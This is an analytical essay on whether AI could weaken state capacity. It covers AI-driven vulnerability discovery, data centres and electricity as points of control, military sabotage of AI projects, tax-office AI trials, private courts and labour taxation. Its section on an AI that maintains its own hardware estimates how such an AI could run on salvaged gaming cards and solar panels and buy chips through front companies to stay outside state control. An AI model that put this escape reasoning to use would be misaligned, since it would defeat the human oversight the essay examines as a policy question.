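AI has sped up the search for software flaws much more than their repair. It has also made two people more likely to find the same flaw within a short time. Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days to repair a serious flaw before publishing it. From January 2027 it will give them 30, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies,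 but if they miss it, attackers can read about the flaw before anyone has repaired it.

One lasting advantage for defenders is that they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had helped it find in an earlier version. According to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI exposes weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and has not created new kinds of attack. If he is right, defenders could in time fix most of these weaknesses. The exceptions would be old systems that nobody can update, which hospitals and local councils often have.

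### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and giving it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It added about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The head start was short because GPT-5.5 did about as well in AISI's tests within roughly a month, and in June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

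Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. By July they had found at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these numbers come from only 33 organisations, which together had released over 9,300 repairs. That is roughly one repair for every 14 flaws, though a single repair can fix several.

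Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, had the worst delays. Volunteers maintain much of it. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 findings, of which it had marked 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, which counted only 15 new repairs since September.

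That count probably exaggerates the failure. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many of the findings may be duplicates or false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But 217 repairs is only about 4% even of the 5,500 flaws in Anthropic's October figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had already complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain.

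Companies that own their code did much better. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that the shortage is more of people with the time and authority to change the software than of good AI. Governments also depend on open-source software, and paying its maintainers would be one of the simpler ways to shorten the delay in repairs.

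VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Early access may have prevented attacks on the others, or those flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

### Protection supplied by private companies

Anthropic, not a government, first decided who would get Mythos. Since October it has offered three levels of access, and it and American officials together vet applicants for the highest. That level is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight control and transfers between banks. Other governments have no such role, although their banks and power grids face the same attacks.

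Governments never provided most computer security, so this is a smaller transfer of power than it may seem. Companies guard their own networks, software makers repair their own products, and the police usually arrive after the damage. After the Binance theft, the thieves moved most of the money within about 20 minutes. Tether and Circle could freeze part of it because they control the digital currencies they issue. The FBI published a list of 628 addresses and asked private companies to block payments connected to them.

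A state can buy protection from a company without losing capacity. Two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Britain didn't build the leading models, but its government is better protected than it would be without them.

Who the supplier is matters when a government can't judge what it is buying, switch to another supplier or give the supplier orders. Britain can judge the models fairly well, because AISI employs people who test them. It can also choose between suppliers, since OpenAI runs a similar access programme. The Pentagon's quick switch from Anthropic to OpenAI showed how useful that choice is to armed forces. Britain has less power to give suppliers orders. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, warned that if the state cannot control the technology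 the country depends on, the public can't either. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that the minister's plan gave the government no new regulatory power and AI developers no new duties.

Private protection is also uneven. A bank can get early access to a model and has engineers to act on the results, while a small company may have neither. In her April letter, Kendall said government action alone would not be enough and that attackers go where defences are weakest. If that remains true, a state could protect its own offices well and still become worse at protecting the public.

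The NCSC has proposed a national "Cyber Shield", in which AI agents would look for weaknesses and respond to attacks as they happen. This could give everyone else some of the protection that large companies have, and the government would have a direct role in providing it. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that a mistaken response could disrupt a hospital as much as an attack. He adds that AI can't make up for an organisation not knowing what equipment it has or who is responsible for it.

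## Large data centres and the need for electricity

A common objection to the idea that AI could weaken the state is that AI depends on physical resources that governments can cut off. The models that broke into AISI's hardest test network ran on chips in data centres, and those chips need electricity. AI models also need cooling, land, spare parts and usually somebody's permission. Governments own or regulate the electricity grid, decide what people may build, license chip exports and can send police to any building on their territory. An official can have a data centre disconnected without understanding the models it runs or being cleverer than them. If the objection is right, people cannot use powerful AI for long against the wishes of the state they live in.

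### Colossus 2 and Horinger

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that in August 2026 the site had 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment, which had as much computing power as 1.1 million H100 chips. The site had cost about $36 billion. Cooling and other losses typically add another 30% to the power the computing equipment draws. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI.

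Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and the power for its equipment at 170 MW. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its directory *AI data centers* that Horinger had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% as much electricity for its equipment as Colossus 2, but Huawei's chips do only about 40% as much computing per unit of power as those in Colossus 2.

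Horinger could use more electricity if it had more chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Horinger's substation can supply 304 MW. Power is cheap in the region. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) puts the price at about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, compared with about 0.80 in Beijing. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site in the region, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

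China has the land, the electricity and a government that wants data centres, but it is still short of computing power because it cannot freely buy American chips or make enough of its own. A private group that had to hide from its government would be short of land, electricity, government support and chips.

Neither site could be kept secret. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations. The size of the cooling equipment shows how much heat it can remove, which gives a rough figure for the electricity the chips use. A research group can do this with images anyone can buy, and a government could also ask the electricity company. In September, though, Epoch AI's catalogue covered only 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

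### The electricity needed by a million AI workers

How far the need for large data centres protects the state depends on how much hardware each AI needs. Suppose that an "AI worker", one copy of a model doing a skilled person's job, needs eight AI chips that draw 10 kW in all. A million AI workers would need eight million chips and 10 GW, about ten times the power of the Colossus 2 data centre. In January 2026, all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. Nobody could hide a workforce of that size or run it without a government's consent.

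The figure of 10 kW is about right for eight H100s but low for newer chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the first Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. One part of Colossus 2 has 110,000 newer chips and 220 MW, or 2 kW per chip. Eight of these newer chips would draw 16 kW, though they would also do much more computing than eight H100s.

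Suppose Steven Byrnes is right that an AI worker needs only one gaming card. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so a million of them, spread over a million homes, would need up to 0.45 GW. Each card would use up to about 11 kWh a day, roughly what an electric car needs to drive 35 miles. The electricity company would see the extra use on the meter but could not easily tell what caused it.

| AI workers | Eight AI chips each | One gaming card each |
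|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kW | 0.45 kW |
| 100 | 1 MW | 45 kW |
| 10,000 | 100 MW | 4.5 MW |
| 1 million | 10 GW | 450 MW |

The gaming cards need 22 times less electricity, but it matters more that they are spread out. A single building that drew 450 MW would be easy to find, since it would use more than twice as much as Horinger. To stop a million cards in a million homes, officials would have to identify the homes or cut power to whole districts, including refrigerators, hospitals and police stations. American officials would also face legal limits on searching. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house where they suspected someone was growing cannabis under lamps.

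Even with the larger hardware requirement, the objection applies mainly to large groups of AI workers. Ten of them would need 80 chips and 100 kW, less than a large supermarket uses. A criminal gang could probably hide the equipment in an ordinary commercial building. Ten tireless experts would not be enough to replace a ministry, but they might be enough for fraud or hacking.

The example also assumes that each worker has eight chips to itself, but data centres usually share chips among many copies. If eight chips could support 20 workers, a million workers would need only 0.5 GW, almost as little as with gaming cards. The chips would still be in a few buildings with known owners. For a state that wants to keep control of AI through the electricity supply, total demand therefore matters less than whether the chips stay in large data centres.

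### Limits on building and grid connections

American voters have begun to restrict data centres, mostly for reasons that have little to do with state capacity. Their main concerns included electricity bills, water, noise and land. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The most common rule capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 MW. Colossus 2 has almost 40 times that much power. At 10 kW per worker, a site under the cap could run 2,500 AI workers.

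Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an opposition group's estimate that technology companies and their allies spent about 100 times as much as the local campaigns. The group has an interest in the dispute, but if its estimate is even roughly right, the companies' spending did not give them much control over local planning.

State governments may go further. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. According to Slade, Stockton and colleagues, whose newsletter article *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* favours such limits, the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had already paused new data centre connections to the state's grid during an energy audit. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in December 2025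 that he would push for a national moratorium. Ruddock's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (2025) found that towns or counties in at least fourteen states had imposed their own by then.

These limits mostly apply to new sites. State law often protects projects that are already approved, and National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. The votes could therefore slow the growth of AI while strengthening the few companies that already have large sites. A government that depended on those companies would have fewer alternative suppliers.

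### Attacks in war and sabotage

In war, a state can destroy a data centre. Fortune (2026) reports that in early March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran launched the drones after American and Israeli strikes on its territory. At one Emirati site the grid connection failed and a fire started. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, but firefighters ordered Amazon to shut down the ones at this site, according to Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026).

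By August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them in Iran, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again in July because, it said, the company provides computing for American military intelligence. An insurer told CNN that owners can do little to protect such buildings from bombs and drones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that in September Amazon advised customers to leave its damaged Gulf sites and gave no date for repairing them. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

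The attacks support the claim that states can stop AI by force, but Amazon could still offer its customers computers in other countries, and a model's owner can likewise keep copies of the weights abroad. The attacks also show that states are vulnerable, since the Gulf governments had made data centres central to their economic plans and couldn't protect them from fairly cheap drones. A government that ran its tax office and courts from one such building could lose both overnight.

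In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful states to use this vulnerability against each other. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it let the rival build AI strong enough to dominate it, or risked the rival losing control of such an AI. Since both sides know this, neither should try to build one. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

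A state could begin by spying on the project. It might then recruit an employee to tamper with the training data, or have hackers make the chips fail more often. Training often goes wrong anyway, so the victim might not suspect sabotage. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling system or a nearby power station, and only later turn to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

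An owner could bury the data centre, but by one estimate this would take three to five times as long as building above ground and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the site and adding chips later would be difficult, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The United Arab Emirates was nevertheless considering underground data centres by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

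The Gulf attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable but weak evidence for this kind of deterrence. They took place in a war that had already begun, and most of the targets were commercial cloud sites. They don't show whether China would risk war with the United States to stop a training run, or whether it would recognise the right run in time.

Sabotage also requires a physical site to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states cannot rely on deterrence against terrorists, so they propose keeping advanced chips away from terrorists, much as governments do with enriched uranium. That would be far harder if a gaming card were enough to run dangerous AI, since shops already sell the cards. A company trying to overpower its own government, as in Cotra's scenario, would be much more exposed to sabotage, because it would need a large data centre and foreign governments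 would have their own reasons to attack it.

### Private power stations

A company can reduce its dependence on the grid by generating its own electricity. SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, did this for its Colossus 2 data centre. According to the research company SemiAnalysis, it bought a former power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, after opposition in Tennessee, and Mississippi regulators soon gave temporary approval for gas turbines there.

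The site grew faster than officials could track it. When civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, they believed it had 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and the data firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that by July the regulator had found 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had previously acknowledged.

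In May the groups asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, and the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The private power station had not made Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, independent of the courts, because a judge could have stopped it by granting the request. But the turbines were still running at the end of July. The company then agreed to a timetable for removing all 69 but would keep 41 permanent turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026).

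In November, Mississippi upheld the permit for those 41 generators, which have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Colossus 2 also joined the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid at the start of December (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the connection would provide almost another gigawatt, though the utility did not confirm this. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, so even a company able to build its own power station has chosen to buy electricity from the government as well.

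Officials had the power to stop Colossus 2 but preferred to negotiate. By June the site was also supplying Anthropic, so shutting it down would have affected many people outside the two states. A company that builds first and asks for permission later can make a shutdown so disruptive that officials hesitate. That helps a few large companies far more than a group of criminals, because no governor would make an exception for criminals.

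### Governments that compete for data centres

Owners can also look for a friendlier government. SpaceX's planned $20 billion-plus data centre in Southaven is the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history, according to Converge Digest. Musk announced two more there in the week before the November elections (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). In China, data centres that use domestic chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. The Gulf states have promised to invest more than $2 trillion in AI-related projects with the United States.

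With so many offers, a company can play governments off against each other to win weaker rules. But a data centre is much harder to move than the model it runs. A company can copy the weights to another country within hours, but they are useless there without thousands of chips, a building and a power supply. Colossus 2 took about eight months from the start of land clearing to its first working group of chips, which was exceptionally fast. The first building at Horinger took about 20 months. An owner who feared a shutdown would need a second site ready beforehand.

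If a data centre moved abroad, the new host government would have the same power to cut off its electricity. American export rules also affect who can get advanced chips abroad, and a small country might be less able than the United States to defend the site. Moving therefore shifts some control from one government to another. An owner with large sites in several countries would be in the strongest position, because a single government could shut down only part of its business.

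A data centre in orbit would have plenty of sunlight for power and would not disturb neighbours with noise, but its owner could not easily replace a broken chip. The data centre would still need a launch from some country's territory, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it.

### AI that maintains its own hardware

An AI would be most independent if it could keep itself running without grid electricity, rented space or purchased parts. Its robots would install and clean solar panels and replace worn-out parts with salvaged ones. Nobody has built such a system, but its requirements are fairly easy to estimate.

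On a small scale, electricity would be the easiest requirement to meet. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces about 80 watts on average, counting nights and clouds. Six panels and a battery could run one gaming card, though the rest of the computer would need a few more panels. An AI worker running on eight AI chips would need about 125. A million such workers would need 125 million panels, which would cover about 250 square kilometres and be easily visible in satellite images.

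Spare parts are harder. If one chip in ten failed each year and the AI had no replacements, it would lose half its chips in under seven years. Most electronic waste would not help. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that the chips in washing machines, microwaves and car engines cannot do the calculations a large model needs. The AI would have to salvage AI chips or gaming cards.

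Gaming graphics cards are easy to find. If one card could run the AI, a cupboard of spares might last for decades, and the batteries would probably wear out before the cards did. Such an AI could keep running without anyone's permission, but it could not expand beyond the hardware it found.

To grow, a self-sufficient AI would need new chips, and Huawei's experience shows how hard they are to make. Huawei has a skilled workforce and the support of the Chinese state, but it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The AI would need that memory too, along with pure silicon, special chemicals, precise optics and the machines that print circuits. Its robots would have to reproduce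 work now spread over thousands of companies in many countries.

Musk's companies may come closest to owning the whole supply chain. Besides data centres and a power station, Musk has announced a 100-million-square-foot chip factory in Texas called Terafab, according to Slade and colleagues. The state's next governor wants to halt data centre construction, and the factory would presumably have to buy its circuit-printing machines from the same few suppliers as other chipmakers.

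Very capable AI might eventually design simpler chips that robots could make in a small workshop. Until then, an AI outside the state's control could get new chips more easily by buying them than by making them. It could pay people to buy them through front companies, as smugglers already do for Chinese customers. Investigators could look for the money, sellers and delivery address it would need.

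## A tax office that did not act on its fraud-detection model

A tax department in India tested an AI model that was good at finding companies that existed only on paper. The department did not cancel significantly more of their registrations or recover significantly more tax as a result. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) call their study of the test, *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, a cautionary tale. It is good evidence of how a tax office can fail to act on accurate findings. It is weak evidence about what general AI could do in a tax office, because it was an early study of a narrow model that could only rank firms by how suspicious they looked.

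### How the model found bogus firms

India's Goods and Services Tax is a value-added tax. A business charges tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases and sends the government the difference. Suppose a furniture maker collects 300,000 rupees of tax from its customers and has paid 100,000 to its suppliers, so it owes 200,000. If it buys a false invoice showing another 150,000 of tax on timber that nobody delivered, it owes only 50,000. The invoice comes from a bogus firm, which has a tax registration but no actual business and disappears without paying the 150,000.

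Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* that such firms cost the government roughly $300 million a year in Delhi alone. They also place the field test in Delhi, but ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, which sets out the project's plan, names Punjab. Barwahwala and colleagues mention only "an Indian state".

The researchers trained the model on several years of tax returns and on records of earlier inspections. Because returns show who sold to whom, the model could analyze networks of firms as well as individual firms. It detected signs of fraud such as several firms selling goods to each other in a circle, or profit margins that no real business could have.

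The department knew a firm was bogus only if somebody had inspected it. A firm that nobody had inspected might be honest, or it might be bogus and not yet caught. *Who's bogus?* (2018), the researchers' earlier work on Delhi's returns, calls this problem one-sided labels. In slides on the project, Reich (2019) proposed reducing it by feeding the result of each new inspection back into the model.

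Inspectors then went to look for the firms. They found that 53% of the model's picks were fake, compared with 38% under the department's usual method, according to *AI for social good*, an article from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Reich had expected at least 75% of the model's top 400 picks to be fake, though that estimate may have covered a different set of firms.

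To measure the effect of the inspections, the researchers excluded a random group of firms from them. If inspections led to enforcement, the department should have cancelled more registrations and recovered more tax among the inspected firms, but neither figure was significantly higher. The study may have missed a small effect, but it found no gain close to what the model's accuracy seemed to make possible.

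### Why the department did so little

One of the two explanations Barwahwala and colleagues give is friction between the model and the department's existing systems. Bullock and colleagues, who use the study as an example of slow adoption, say the department had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them, so its follow-up was late and inconsistent. Mittra and colleagues add that the staff were short of resources.

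The other explanation is selection bias. The model was trained on firms that officials had chosen to inspect, so its predictions partly reflected whom officials already suspected. It may have led inspectors to some firms that the department would have closed anyway. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* makes the related point that such models are trained on signs that only roughly match what the law lets officials act on. An empty office is suspicious, for example, but under Indian law an official must still give the firm a chance to be heard before cancelling its registration.

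In a separate crackdown in Delhi, officials identified bogus firms faster than they cancelled the firms' registrations. The Tribune reported that they had inspected 16,141 suspicious dealers and found 4,618 of them bogus. By then, they had cancelled 1,282 registrations and sent notices to another 3,221 dealers, whose cases were still open.

Fraudsters benefit from delays in cancelling bogus firms. Suppose a gang uses AI to register one bogus firm a day and the department takes 90 days to cancel each one. The gang will have about 90 firms operating at any time. A model that spots every firm on its first day won't reduce that number if the paperwork still takes 90 days. Cutting the paperwork to ten days would reduce it to about ten, even without a better model.

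The study is the clearest support for an institutional objection to predictions about AI and the state, which is that a correct answer changes nothing until someone with the authority, a procedure and a budget acts on it. The problem is older than AI. Mittra and colleagues cite research on Uganda in which buyers and sellers reported different amounts for the same trade in 79% of the monthly records compared. The tax authority held both sets of figures and had not noticed the discrepancies.

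### Tax offices where better targeting worked

*Ghosting Tax* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) describes a different approach to the same kind of fraud in Ecuador. The tax authority wrote to the clients of fake firms, told them how much in false deductions it had found, and gave them ten working days to justify the transactions or correct their returns. The clients paid $20.6 million in back taxes within three months. Unlike a bogus firm, a client usually has a real address and something to lose, and the letter made the client responsible for responding.

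How much AI contributed is unclear. The International Growth Centre's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* credits machine learning with finding the fake firms. But Carrillo and colleagues show that false transactions clustered at and just below $5,000, a pattern an analyst could have found with a spreadsheet.

Customs officers have an even simpler job, since they can hold the goods until the importer pays. In a study in Paraguay, officers found fraud in 73% of the shipments an algorithm chose, compared with 18% under the old method, and full inspections fell by around 70%. At those rates, 30 inspections would catch about 22 frauds, where 100 used to catch 18. The study is still under way, so the figures may change.

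Senegal has used algorithms to value property and to choose which firms to audit, with different results. J-PAL reports that the property algorithm increased the tax base and raised revenue, though it tended to overvalue the cheapest homes. Officials entered a property's features, and the algorithm calculated a figure they needed for the tax bill anyway. With the audit algorithm, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits it chose than those inspectors chose. They may have had good reason, because the inspectors' choices uncovered more evasion.

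Other claims of success are harder to judge. The Week's *Bogus billing scam of Rs 1,500 cr unearthed in Punjab* (2025) reports that Punjab's finance minister credited 15 software modules, developed with an Indian engineering institute, for a crackdown on false billing. This was a politician's account with no comparison group. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that few evaluations of AI in public programmes have been completed so far.

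### AI use in governments and businesses

The International Growth Centre reports that by the end of 2025, 80% of the tax offices in a Commonwealth survey had deployed AI or were close to doing so. Half said they used it to detect fraud, but only 27% had a specialised AI or data team. For governments as a whole, J-PAL cites an index in which 70% of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported using AI to improve their internal work.

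About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%.

These numbers don't show that governments are ahead. A whole country can count as a user because one ministry has a chatbot, whereas the Census Bureau counts businesses one by one, and most of them are small. The average business is also the wrong comparison for a tax office, which needs to keep up with tax advisers and fraudsters. No survey covers how many fraudsters use AI.

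Organisations can also use AI without gaining much from it. Britain's tax authority recorded 5.48 million conversations with its digital assistant in 2024-25, and 62% did not need a member of staff, but that figure does not show how many taxpayers got the right answer and how many gave up. Among companies, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, no higher than the year before.

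### How the objection applies to both sides

People who want to evade or rival the state also need others to act on their AI's findings and designs. Suppose a small company's AI correctly finds that a supplier has overcharged the company by $2 million. If the supplier refuses to refund the money, the company needs a court. If the AI designs a better battery, the company needs a loan, a factory lease and a way to stop competitors copying the design. States supply or back most of this through contract law, bank regulation and property rights. Even the group with the most capable AI in the country would struggle to build anything large if nobody would honour agreements with the group.

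By the same objection, a state could fall behind people whose AI is no better than its own. A tax adviser can move every client to a new scheme in an afternoon, while the tax office may need a new rule, a consultation, retrained staff and a hearing for each taxpayer who objects before it can respond. If AI speeds up the thinking on both sides, these procedural steps take up a growing share of the time, and the government has more of them. Many of them exist to protect honest people from mistakes.

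The objection is weakest when applied to harm that requires nobody's cooperation. A hacker can shut down a pension office without its consent, but can spend a ransom only if someone accepts the money.

### Whether human organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's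 risks.

The Indian study fits this view well. The model did fairly well at judging whether a firm exists, which can be checked. The benefit disappeared when it came to deciding what the department should do next, which was open-ended. McKinsey's figures suggest that private firms have trouble at similar points.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier that slow adoption can be sensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that in 2021 one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* predicted the technology of the early 2020s remarkably well but mostly misjudged its effects on society.

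One reply is that all this evidence comes from tools that could not organise anything. A capable agent in the Indian tax department could have opened a case for every flagged firm, booked the inspections, drafted the notices, reminded officials of deadlines and told their manager which cases had stalled. That would have removed much of the friction, if Bullock and colleagues are right that nobody was keeping track. Today's agents may not be reliable enough to run an office alone, since none of the six models in Epoch AI's November test matched an employee, but they can easily keep a list of unfinished cases.

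An agent still could not have cancelled a registration, because the law gives that power to an official. Parliament could change the law, and tax offices already issue some penalties automatically. But the officials might not want the help. An earlier pilot in Delhi, EDI's *Who is Bogus?*, aimed to show whether the main obstacle was finding the firms, collecting the money or corruption. A corrupt official would ignore an agent's reminders as easily as a model's list, though the reminders would leave a record.

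The reply is stronger for new organisations. A new company, legal or criminal, has no old procedures to replace and can give agents whatever authority its owners like. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right about the average pace of change and still underestimate how far a few new groups could get ahead of a government. Those groups would then have to deal with everyone else's institutions, unless they could do without them.

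### Private courts, reputations and digital money

Some people expect private services to replace public ones. In Hammond's scenario, for example, companies run cities and AI judges settle disputes. Such services can work well while everyone cooperates, but they are harder to rely on when someone loses a dispute and refuses to pay.

Private arbitration already handles many disputes, and AI could make it much cheaper, but it still relies on public courts. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce awards made abroad, so a winner can usually claim the loser's property in almost any country. Arbitration designed for the internet has also needed the courts. On Kleros, an online service, anonymous jurors earn cryptocurrency for voting on disputes. When an arbitrator in Mexico used it to decide a rent dispute, the landlord relied on a Mexican court to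 enforce the result.

The two sides can avoid the court by handing over a deposit first, which the arbitrator pays to the winner. This works for a $500 website, but a builder who deposits $100,000 and then puts up a roof that does $1 million of damage has good reason to refuse to pay the other $900,000. Larger deposits would solve this, but few small firms have that much money to tie up.

Reputation can also replace some of what courts do. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how New York's diamond dealers settled disputes among themselves. If a dealer refused to pay, the trade put up the dealer's picture in its clubrooms around the world, and few people would do business with that dealer again. The threat works as long as future business is worth more than cheating. A dealer who expects to earn $50,000 a year for ten more years would be foolish to steal $100,000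 but might be tempted by $2 million.

It also requires people to know whom they are dealing with. Expulsion has little effect on an AI agent that can return the next day under a new name, as India's bogus firms do. A reputation system for agents would have to either link each one to a person or company or require a deposit. The link would be easiest to make through government passports and company registers, while a deposit would have the same drawbacks as before.

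Digital money comes closest to working without the state, because a Bitcoin payment needs no bank and the payer can't take it back. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when certain conditions are met, can carry out part of an agreement automatically. But it controls only what is on the blockchain. If someone buys a house with Bitcoin and the seller won't move out, no program can remove the seller. The police or a private group would have to do it by force. A private group that did this regularly across a whole district would be close to becoming a small state.

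Even on the blockchain, people sometimes want a higher authority. In 2016 someone exploited a mistake in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and took about a third of its money. The program had done what its code allowed, but most users of Ethereum, the blockchain it ran on, agreed to change the shared record and return the money. A minority refused and kept using the old version. The users had in effect voted on who owned what, which would be a slow and uncertain way to settle ordinary disputes.

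None of these substitutes could replace the courts and police for everyone, but a government can still lose revenue to them. If two agents trade software for Bitcoin and each puts down a small deposit, they may never need a judge, and the tax office may never learn of the sale. Dozens of governments have agreed to share information on people's cryptocurrency dealings from 2027, using reports from cryptocurrency exchanges. Those reports will help with traders who convert their Bitcoin into dollars or euros, but much less with those who spend it directly.

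## The proposal to tax AI use

AI can reduce a government's revenue even if nobody cheats on their taxes. In Hammond's scenario, tax audits collapse, but even perfect audits would not help a government whose main source of revenue was shrinking. Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. If AI did the work and the AI's owners received the income, these countries would collect less unless they changed their taxes.

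### How much revenue depends on work

OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives these shares of total tax revenue for 2023:

| Country | Personal income tax | Social contributions | Both together | Tax on company profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 63.5% | 8.6% |
| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 64.8% | 6.0% |
| Japan | 18.3% | 39.1% | 57.4% | 13.9% |
| Chile | 9.3% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 25.3% |

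Personal income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and some business profits, so the combined column overstates how much revenue comes from work. But employees' pay was the main source of income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) had a breakdown. Chile relies much less on taxing work, and gets a quarter of its revenue from company profits and over 40% from value-added tax.

Value-added tax is only a partial answer, because people who lose their wages also spend less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI able to do nearly all paid work could gradually erode both labour income and human consumption, the two main things that governments tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take from them a formula for the most a government could collect from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

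s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour gets 60% of income, 26% when it gets 30%, and under 10% when it gets 10%. As labour's share falls, a government eventually can't make up the lost revenue by taxing the remaining workers more.

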